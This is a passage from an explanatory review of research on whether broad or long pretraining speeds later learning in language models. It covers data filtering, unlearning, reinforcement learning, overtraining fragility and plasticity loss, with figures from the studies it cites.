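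The same study found a clearer benefit from varying how the training text presented the new material. The researchers rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, and kept the total amount of text on the subject fixed. In the version of the experiment closest to ordinary pretraining, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the documents and paraphrases scored 41.7% on questions that required combining facts. It scored 49.2% when the training text also included the varied rewritings. The benefit grew with model size and was small in a one-billion-parameter model. This is a benefit of breadth, but the variety came during the new learning rather than before it.

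### Leaving a subject out

A stronger test is to remove a subject from pretraining and see how hard it is to teach afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering out text on a sensitive area of biology to make models safer. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design on 550 billion tokens each, with or without that text. The filtered models did about as well on general tests but knew much less about the missing subject.

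The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens from the missing subject, over 10,000 training steps. These models still performed worse than the unfiltered model. They answered questions well when the input included a passage containing the answer, so they lacked the knowledge rather than the ability to read or reason about it.

The result is evidence against the idea that broad pretraining makes every subject quick to learn. The filtered models had read hundreds of billions of tokens on other subjects, but they still couldn't learn the missing specialist subject from a few hundred million more. Relevant pretraining evidently saves a great deal of later training. But the unfiltered model already knew the subject, so the comparison mostly shows how much the models knew at the start. To test learning speed, researchers would need to give both models discoveries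 in the field that neither had read about.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar test with medicine, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective method removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Its scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight loss in biology.

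They also compared filtering with unlearning, in which a model first learns a subject normally and further training then disrupts its internal representations of that subject. At first, the unlearned model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. But at the largest size, it returned to the level of an ordinary model with a thirteenth as much medical text as the model whose training had left out medical words and phrases, and about two-thirds as much as the model whose training had left out whole medical documents.

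A higher starting score can't explain this result, because the unlearned model started behind and still finished first. Earlier exposure to medicine clearly made later training on medicine faster. The most likely reason is that unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it, so fine-tuning only had to uncover it. Such recovery matters a good deal for safety, but it differs from learning something new.

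### Varying the mix while keeping its size fixed

None of these experiments varies only the breadth of pretraining. Robotics experiments come closest, because researchers can collect demonstrations of many tasks and choose exactly which ones a model sees. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three pretraining sets of equal size from more than a million demonstrations recorded on one type of robot. They then fine-tuned every model on the same examples of four tasks, such as pouring water and making a sandwich. A score of 1 means that the robot completed every step.

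| Pretraining data | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the collection, from few settings | 0.33 |
| A tenth of the collection, from the most relevant tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the collection, sampled from every task | 0.46 |
| The whole collection | 0.58 |

This result does isolate breadth. Relevance can't explain it, because the set sampled from every task contained fewer demonstrations of the skills the robot would later need than the set of relevant tasks did (59% compared with 71%). Choosing variety over relevance raised the score by 0.10, almost as much as the 0.12 gained from then using ten times as much data.

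Shi and colleagues tested these models after a single amount of fine-tuning, which gives one point on each learning curve, so their results don't establish that the robot learned faster. The model with the most varied pretraining may have learned more from each example, or it may have been ahead before fine-tuning began.

Other kinds of variety were less useful. In a separate comparison, the researchers adapted two models to a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. One model had been pretrained on data from 22 kinds of robot, including that arm and the same set of tasks. The other had been pretrained on a single, different robot. With 125 demonstrations per task, the model with the more varied pretraining was slightly ahead, perhaps because it had already been trained on the arm and the tasks. The two were level at 250 demonstrations, and with more data the model pretrained on one robot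 did better. The broader model therefore started better but improved more slowly, though the pretraining datasets also differed in quality and in the tasks they covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robot variety. Variation between the human operators was unhelpful. When the researchers evened out differences in how fast the operators moved the robot, the average score on the original four tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53.

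Other robotics results are harder to interpret. In *MESA* (2026), a robot model called π0.5 did better with 10 demonstrations per task than its predecessor, π0, did with 100, but the two models differ in more than the breadth of their pretraining. Adding demonstrations of 736 further tasks to the fine-tuning data, with the computing budget fixed, produced no consistent benefit. The extra tasks used the same actions on different objects, so they may not have added the kind of variety that helps.

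*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 kitchen tasks in its pretraining data, so adding tasks also adds data. This pretraining gave models little immediate ability on new multi-step tasks. The best of four models completed 4.4% of the multi-step tasks it had never practised, compared with 9.6% of those it had.

In language, the evidence for breadth at a fixed size is weaker. Estève and colleagues found an advantage for diverse French text when they trained only the final layer. The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network, which is more common and closer to learning after release. It also disappeared with larger pretraining sets, perhaps because a large random sample is already diverse enough.

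A more radical way to broaden training is to start with data that isn't language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models to predict patterns on a simulated grid, in which each cell changes according to a hidden rule. These models then learned language up to 1.6 times as fast as models without the grid training. Since the grids contain no words or facts, the models seem to have learned a general skill at finding rules.

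Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced an improvement of this kind, then found that much of it depended on how they set the network's initial weights. With a better setting, the model without grid training caught up. When they tuned the settings for every method, grid training still helped models later trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Using the same computing power to train on language instead worked as well or better in nearly every test, even when that meant repeating the same text several times.

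## The view that pretraining raises the starting level but not the speed

A pretrained model can look like a quick learner because it could already do most of what it seems to learn. Suppose a model starts writing good contract summaries after seeing ten examples. The examples may only have shown it which of the many styles from its pretraining to use. The head-start view holds that this is the usual case, and that pretraining does not speed up learning from that point on.

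If this view is right, more pretraining should not help a model learn entirely new material, and training after release should mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Each prediction holds in some experiments and fails in others.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience, and he treats skill as the output of this process. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

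Chollet's example of skill without efficiency is a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it makes the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but storing more would never improve how it handles a situation unlike those it has stored. A developer can produce skill this way with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is little evidence of how efficiently the system learns. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies this idea by counting how many actions a system needs to complete an unfamiliar environment on first exposure and comparing that with how many people need.

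Knowledge and learning ability are not fully separate, as Chollet concedes in a footnote, because knowledge itself helps people acquire skills. Whether pretraining helps language models in the same way is an empirical question.

### Word learning in children and language models

Young children learn words faster over time. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and then looked for the same pattern in language models. The children came from five datasets, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. On at least three occasions, each child's parents filled in a standard checklist of the words the child said.

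Frank modelled each child's chance of saying each word:

log-odds of saying the word = ξ + κ × log(*t*/18) + log *H* − δ

Here *t* is the child's age in months, ξ is the child's basic learning efficiency, *H* is the number of waking hours in a month, and δ is the difficulty of the word. The exponent κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every hour of hearing language adds the same amount of evidence about a word at any age. If κ is above 1, later hours add more.

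Between 18 and 20 months, for instance, the total language a child has heard grows by about 11%. If κ is 1, the odds that the child says a given word also grow by about 11%. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets, so the odds triple or quadruple in those two months.

A version of the model with κ fixed at 1 fitted badly. It predicted that children would learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years. In a separate test on 371 Norwegian children, Frank predicted each child's next checklist from the previous five, and allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92% of the children.

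Frank trained language models with the 2019 GPT-2 architecture on up to 24 million words of speech to and by young children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Frank measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word where it occurs. A word's surprisal falls along an S-shaped curve during training. The steepness of that curve, plotted against the logarithm of the amount of training data, is in the same units as κ, and the values clustered around 1.

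Because these models had gone through the same text 20 times, unlike a child, Frank also trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million, and again found no acceleration. The same curve-fitting still gave values far above 1 for the children's data, so the estimation method did not cause the difference.

Frank also compared the return on new data. The average surprisal of the models, L, followed the curve

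L = E + B / D^β,

where D is the number of words in training, E is the part of the error that no amount of data would remove, and B and β are constants. With β at about 0.32, each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining avoidable error. This held from one to two million words and from ten to twenty million, and it is what Frank means by constant proportional returns. The later doubling takes ten times as many new words, so each word contributes less and less. For children, the proportional return rose with age.

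The models thus knew far more after 20 million words than after one million, but they were no better at learning words. This fits the head-start view, though the models were tiny by present standards, and the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on over 100,000 times as many tokens. Frank left in-context learning out of the comparison, and it usually appears only with far more data than children receive. The study also measured learning during pretraining, so it did not test whether pretraining makes a finished model faster at learning something new.

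The finding that children's learning accelerates relies on parents' reports, which partly reflect how talkative a child has become. Frank fitted curves to existing records rather than running an experiment, so the study can't establish why children accelerate. Their memory and processing speed improve with age, which has no counterpart in a language model. They also use words they know to work out new ones, and only this would be knowledge speeding up learning.

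### Facts the model has never met

Invented facts give a cleaner test, because no model can have learned them already. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted these into the continued pretraining of versions of the OLMo model saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. After each exposure to a passage, they measured how much the model's log probability for a key phrase rose. They tested the original wording, a paraphrase, and questions that required combining several sentences.

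The gain per exposure was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. Weight adjustments normally get smaller as training goes on, which could have hidden an improvement, but the result was the same when the researchers held the size of the adjustments constant. The gain was larger in the seven-billion-parameter model than in the one-billion-parameter model.

Chang and colleagues' result is the best evidence for the head-start view, since the same model learned new facts no faster after nine times as much pretraining. However, it concerns the amount of text, not its variety. Even the least-trained version had already trained on a lot of text, so any gain in learning speed could have come earlier. The earliest version of the smaller model did learn erratically, which suggests that a model needs a minimum amount of pretraining to learn facts stably, much like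 the threshold Simonsmeier and colleagues proposed for students. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ability to learn new facts declines during pretraining, whereas Chang and colleagues found no change. Such a decline would favour the view that long pretraining makes models harder to change.

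How fast a model learns real facts during fine-tuning depends strongly on how well it already knows them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled its answers repeatedly. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. When they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of half known and half unknown facts, it learned the unknown ones substantially more slowly than the known ones.

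Learning unknown facts also made the model less accurate on other facts. When the researchers fine-tuned a model only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of questions about other facts correctly if they stopped training early, but 25.8% if they continued until it had learned the whole set. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) attributes the slow learning to overconfidence. A model trained on facts about one group of people gives confident wrong answers about new people, and fine-tuning takes many steps to correct these answers while quickly degrading its knowledge of the old facts.

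Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how quickly fine-tuning taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the catalogue codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. The model learned latent codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others. Latent codes that it had got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 pass.

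Catalogue codes are arbitrary, so understanding medicine helps little in working them out. The model learned some codes four times as fast, probably because it had already partly learned them, which gave it a head start. The researchers did not control which codes appeared in the pretraining data, but the difference in speed remained after they accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

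Earlier training can still help with new facts by teaching a model how to use them. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), some models first practised answering several forms of request, using either facts about currencies or unrelated capital cities paired with wrong answers. All the models then learned new capitals from plain statements. Those with the earlier practice were much better at producing the new capitals on request, although they had never seen these facts in question form. Even practice with wrong answers helped, so the way of answering must have carried over. The strict head-start view doesn't allow for this, because the practice contained none of the facts the models later had to produce.

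### Bringing out old abilities or adding new ones

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a behaviour more reliable when the model could already reach it, and creation as extending what the model can reach. A better score after training could come from either.

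The usual test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* tries. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts at a problem has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. If training only brings out existing abilities, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k unchanged for large *k*.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given few attempts at a problem, but fell behind them when given many. This held across mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems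 solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On a hard competition set, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of tries will reach some right answers through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one solution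 with sound reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely works.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted a game about building factories that sort robots, and had models write solutions in a programming notation invented for the study. On one family of puzzles, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Rewarding it only for complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

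At the study's default settings, those 450 steps amount to about 346,000 attempts. The model gained an ability it didn't usefully have before, but it needed far more than a handful of examples. In *KARL* (2026), which trained models to search for information, reinforcement learning also improved results at every number of attempts, and the trained model answered questions that the original had failed. But the original had only 16 tries at each question, too few to rule out a latent ability.

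Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Some models also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. Qu then trained all of them with the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table gives their single-attempt success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

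| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

All three models could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own, but two of them learned nothing without examples that combined the operations. The third, Gemma, did learn because it had occasionally succeeded on the training problems, solving 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations together but did not create it, though the paper notes that an earlier experiment found otherwise.

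These results make a head start more important, because with all-or-nothing rewards, a small difference in starting level can determine whether a model learns at all. A model learns from such rewards only if some of its attempts succeed, so one that succeeds once in twenty tries can improve quickly, while one that never succeeds does not improve. Two models at the same level might still learn at the same speed, as the head-start view holds.

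Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested what kind of pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. They pretrained models with one billion and four billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics before reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned faster, but they measured how quickly the error rate fell as training problems were added, whereas Bansal and colleagues compared total gains once training had levelled off.

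When Bansal and colleagues instead added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the smaller model's pretraining, its gain from reinforcement learning grew substantially. In this experiment, greater size raised only the starting level, while relevant text also increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Because the added text was narrow, the result is better evidence for the value of relevance than of breadth. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, with computing power fixed, using part of it for an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

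Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a base model. They saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. That fine-tuning can't fully explain the narrowing, since Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments.

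### Whether the difference matters after release

For someone using a released model, it may not matter whether ten examples taught an ability or brought it out, because either way the model can now do something it couldn't reliably do before. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short period of training led a model to solve 29 school-level mathematics problems that the base model had been getting wrong. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, but on average it succeeded in only 23.5% of single attempts. This is elicitation by the definition above, but it is still a large change in what the model does.

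Breadth matters even if the head-start view is entirely right. A model pretrained on more subjects has more partial abilities that a little training could make reliable. It would adapt quickly to many tasks without being any better at learning, and would adapt more slowly to tasks that pretraining had not covered.

The distinction is more useful for predicting changes before they happen. A developer can look for a latent ability by giving the model many attempts at a task, since a single attempt will often miss it. This is practical for short problems whose answers a program can check, but hundreds of attempts may be impractical for a task that takes an agent hours.

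Even after many attempts, the developer may not find the ability. Qu's Gemma model failed all 150 test problems with 64 tries at each, yet improved with reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' model also learned puzzles it had always failed, but only after hundreds of thousands of practice attempts. Repeated failure is therefore better evidence that a model won't learn an ability from a few examples than that it won't learn it from long training.

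## The view that long pretraining makes models harder to change

On the third view, extra pretraining can slow a model's later learning or make it lose more of its old abilities as it learns. These two problems would matter in different ways after release. If the head-start view is right, by contrast, extra pretraining is at worst useless for later learning.

### Better before fine-tuning and worse after it

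The best-known evidence comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions saved at several points during pretraining. They fine-tuned each version on the same requests and replies, a process called instruction tuning, using the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each weight adjustment) that produced the best replies for that version.

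Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining always gave a better model before instruction tuning. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They used the term "catastrophic overtraining" for this effect, in which pretraining a model beyond some point makes it worse after fine-tuning.

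The name is stronger than the evidence from full-sized models. The researchers saw no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, and only some of the model's older abilities got worse. The saved versions also came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell steadily, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens.

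### Why the same change does more damage

To remove that difference, the researchers trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε

The researchers added Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to each model's weights, using the same strength regardless of how long the model had pretrained, and measured how much worse it became at predicting ordinary web text. Models with longer pretraining worsened more, an effect the researchers call progressive sensitivity.

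When noise is added to a model, its error is the error it had before plus the damage the noise does. Early in pretraining, the model improves quickly and the damage is small, so the total error falls. Later, the model improves slowly while the damage keeps growing, so the total rises, forming a U-shaped curve. Stronger noise moves the bottom of the U earlier in pretraining, so a model can seem safe from overtraining under a mild change but not under a larger one.

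Springer and colleagues also worked out this effect for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the network's error by σ², but gives the noise one more thing to disturb. In the idealised case, the noisy network's error changes by

(2dγ² − σ) × σ,

where d is the width of the network and γ the strength of the noise. Suppose that 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the noisy network's error by 6, but learning a feature of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Late pretraining adds mostly weak features, which improve the undisturbed network but make the disturbed one worse.

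Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but it produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning worsened its predictions of web text. The distance the weights moved during fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining. Longer pretraining therefore did not make the weights harder to move, but it made the same amount of movement more harmful.

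This fragility is different from slow learning. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task. Even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each new task, long pretraining eventually made models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks. On two of the six, it also made them worse at the new task.

Fine-tuning a fragile model after release could cause more unintended changes. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to write better insurance letters might also alter how it handles arithmetic or medical questions. Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, so their results don't show whether the limits a model has been trained to follow are equally fragile. Other research examines rebound, in which a fine-tuned model returns towards its earlier behaviour when it is trained further.

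### Fragility depends on how the model was trained

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain fragility in terms of the shape of the error around a model's weights. After long pretraining, the weights sit near the bottom of a valley, where small movements in any direction raise the error. For small movements, the increase is approximately

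½ × (distance moved)² × curvature.

Fine-tuning can move the weights some distance in a flat valley with little increase in loss, but the same movement in a narrow valley increases the loss much more. Watts and colleagues found that with standard training methods, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning grew as pretraining went on.

They then pretrained models with a method that steers the weights toward flat valleys. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error most, and uses the result to choose the next adjustment. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning to the same performance on computer code raised the error on general text by about 0.5 after standard pretraining, but by only about 0.1 after pretraining with this method. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining.

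In a larger test, the researchers took a one-billion-parameter model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method for another 50 billion. Compared with standard training, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but made no improvement after fine-tuning on music-related text. The standard model scored slightly higher before fine-tuning (43.2 compared with 42.9) but was not the better model after it.

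The learning rate during pretraining also affects how hard a model is to change. Developers usually lower it towards the end because this improves the base model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined two models whose developers had held the rate constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. The models' sensitivity to noise was flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. In one, the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that lowering the rate improves pretraining scores but makes models less adaptable later.

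Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of learning rate and token count are hard to separate completely.

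Rofin and colleagues also describe the later versions as more prone both to learning new features and to forgetting old ones, which is nearly the opposite of becoming slow to learn.

The fine-tuning method also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to the saved versions of OLMo-1B and compared an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one. Switching gradually and mixing in some of the original pretraining text throughout fine-tuning each reduced the harm from overtraining while keeping strong performance on the new task. A company that fine-tunes an open model usually can't control how the developer pretrained it, but it can use either method if it has suitable general text.

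Fragile models may also be less predictable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how much a small disturbance during training changes the final model. Longer pretraining could make the outcome of fine-tuning more sensitive to such disturbances in two families of language models, but it had the opposite effect in small image models.

### Evidence that learning itself slows down

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured slowness more directly. Plasticity is a model's ability to keep learning new material, and plasticity loss is its decline after long training. The researchers, from the AI company Zyphra, trained models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. They ran up to 48 of these 40-billion-token cycles, with fresh samples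 of text in each.

After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. The main training included no Vietnamese. They recorded each copy's prediction error at regular intervals during the Vietnamese training and calculated the area under the error curve. A smaller area means the error fell sooner or further.

The eight models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the part that stores the vocabulary. The two smallest began to learn less well right after the first cycle. The larger ones first got better at learning Vietnamese and then got worse. The 83-million-parameter model, for example, began to get worse only after the seventh cycle.

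The changes were small. Compared with after the first cycle, the area was at most 0.5% smaller for the 53-million-parameter model and just over 1.5% smaller for the 314-million-parameter model. The area combines where a copy starts with how quickly it improves, like the average score in the earlier comparison of models A and B. Part of the early gain may therefore be a better starting point from related languages.

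The researchers defined the onset of plasticity loss as the point where the area was smallest. They fitted this curve to the eight models:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T, the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can train on before its learning starts to deteriorate, is proportional to P^0.8269, where P is the number of parameters. T is about 360 blocks (1.8 trillion tokens) for a model with one billion parameters and about 1,800 blocks (9 trillion tokens) for one with seven billion. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of parameters multiplies T by only about 1.8.

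These figures are extrapolations, since one billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest model in the study and seven billion is about 22 times. Even among the eight models, the curve was noticeably off for some. If the curve holds for the two Olmo 3 models, neither has reached its onset, which would come at about 9 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 32 trillion for the larger.

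A model learns best at the onset, so a model somewhat past it may still learn faster than it did early in training. According to the formula, the 27-million-parameter model should have reached its onset after about 90 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their predictions agree with Springer and colleagues' results, in which pretraining on more than 2 trillion tokens harmed a one-billion-parameter model but not a seven-billion-parameter one. This is weak support, because the first study measured how efficiently a model learned a new language and the second measured how well a model performed after instruction tuning.

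Ordinary pretraining mixes its sources instead of switching abruptly between languages. The researchers therefore trained their three smallest model sizes, up to 27 million parameters, on all eight languages mixed together, and these models eventually lost plasticity too. So the loss doesn't require abrupt switches, at least in very small models. Its cause remains unclear. Weights tended to grow, and many units in some layers became nearly inactive, but neither change consistently matched the timing of the decline.

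### Narrower use of stored knowledge

An earlier study suggested one way that long pretraining might interfere with learning. Kim and colleagues, who had reported a decline in the ability to learn new facts, looked for its cause in the parts of the network that seem to store much of a model's knowledge. Each of these parts holds a large set of vectors (lists of numbers) and combines them in proportions that depend on the input. The researchers averaged how much each vector contributed over many tokens and converted the averages into shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. They then calculated

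H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

for each layer and added up the results. They call the total knowledge entropy. It is high when a model draws on many vectors and low when it relies on a few. For a layer that uses 1,000 vectors equally, H is about 6.9, and for one that uses only ten it is about 2.3.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The researchers took versions saved at different stages and trained them on medical abstracts mixed with 130 passages about fictional subjects, with each passage appearing ten times. Later versions learned less from the passages and lost more of their general abilities. After this training, versions from about halfway through pretraining had the best overall results.

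Across the saved versions, knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. But anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both. In a better test, the researchers boosted the less active half of the vectors in a fully pretrained model, and it learned more and forgot less. The model still did worse than an earlier version with similar knowledge entropy, so narrower use of the vectors is probably only part of the cause.

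Chang and colleagues found no such decline, but they measured the gain right after each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues tested their models after training on a new kind of text had finished. In Kim's study, the later versions may have learned the facts equally well at first and then overwritten them, which would be another example of fragility. Neither study tested this explanation.

The seven-billion-parameter result also fits the onset formula poorly. The formula predicts that a model of this size will start to become worse at learning at 9 trillion tokens, but this model already had, with pretraining data that contained about 3 trillion. The formula may apply to learning a language but not to learning facts.

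### Earlier training can also make learning easier

A worse base model can be better at learning. Weight decay, a standard part of pretraining, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to four billion parameters at several strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical reasoning, reading comprehension and giving safe answers.

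Stronger weight decay generally gave better results after fine-tuning, as long as it wasn't strong enough to ruin the base model. The clearest case was a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased pretraining error slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. It also did better with weight decay of 1.0, even though its pretraining error rose to 2.706.

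These experiments compared scores after fine-tuning, so they don't establish that the models learned faster. Han and colleagues offer one possible explanation: stronger weight decay organises a model's internal features more clearly, giving fine-tuning a better starting point. Pretraining error would not measure this advantage. In heavily overtrained or very large models, the benefit of a lower pretraining error may outweigh the gain in plasticity. They wrote in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026) that it is still an open question whether the benefit of stronger weight decay carries over to much larger models.

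Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, separated learning speed from starting level much more cleanly. The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness, in which two animals received the same electric shocks but only one could end them. Schulz made pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trained them on a game that required two answers, each A or B. One copy in each pair usually received a reward after answering B and then A, and rarely after anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

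Both copies then learned a new version of the game with different answer symbols. Schulz measured each copy's average improvement over its own starting score, so a higher starting score did not count as learning. The copies that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.02 percentage points more than their twins, and they were ahead in all eight pairs. For two of the four answer sequences, they started behind their twins but overtook them within four updates. Both groups ended at about the same level, so the difference was in how fast they learned.

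A third group of copies received no rewards in the first game and learned the new one about as fast as the twins without control. This means that having control had helped the copies learn, while lacking it had done little harm. But the copies with control had also practised different answers, because their rewards had steered them towards the winning sequence. Other copies that Schulz trained on those answers without the rewards gained most of the same advantage.

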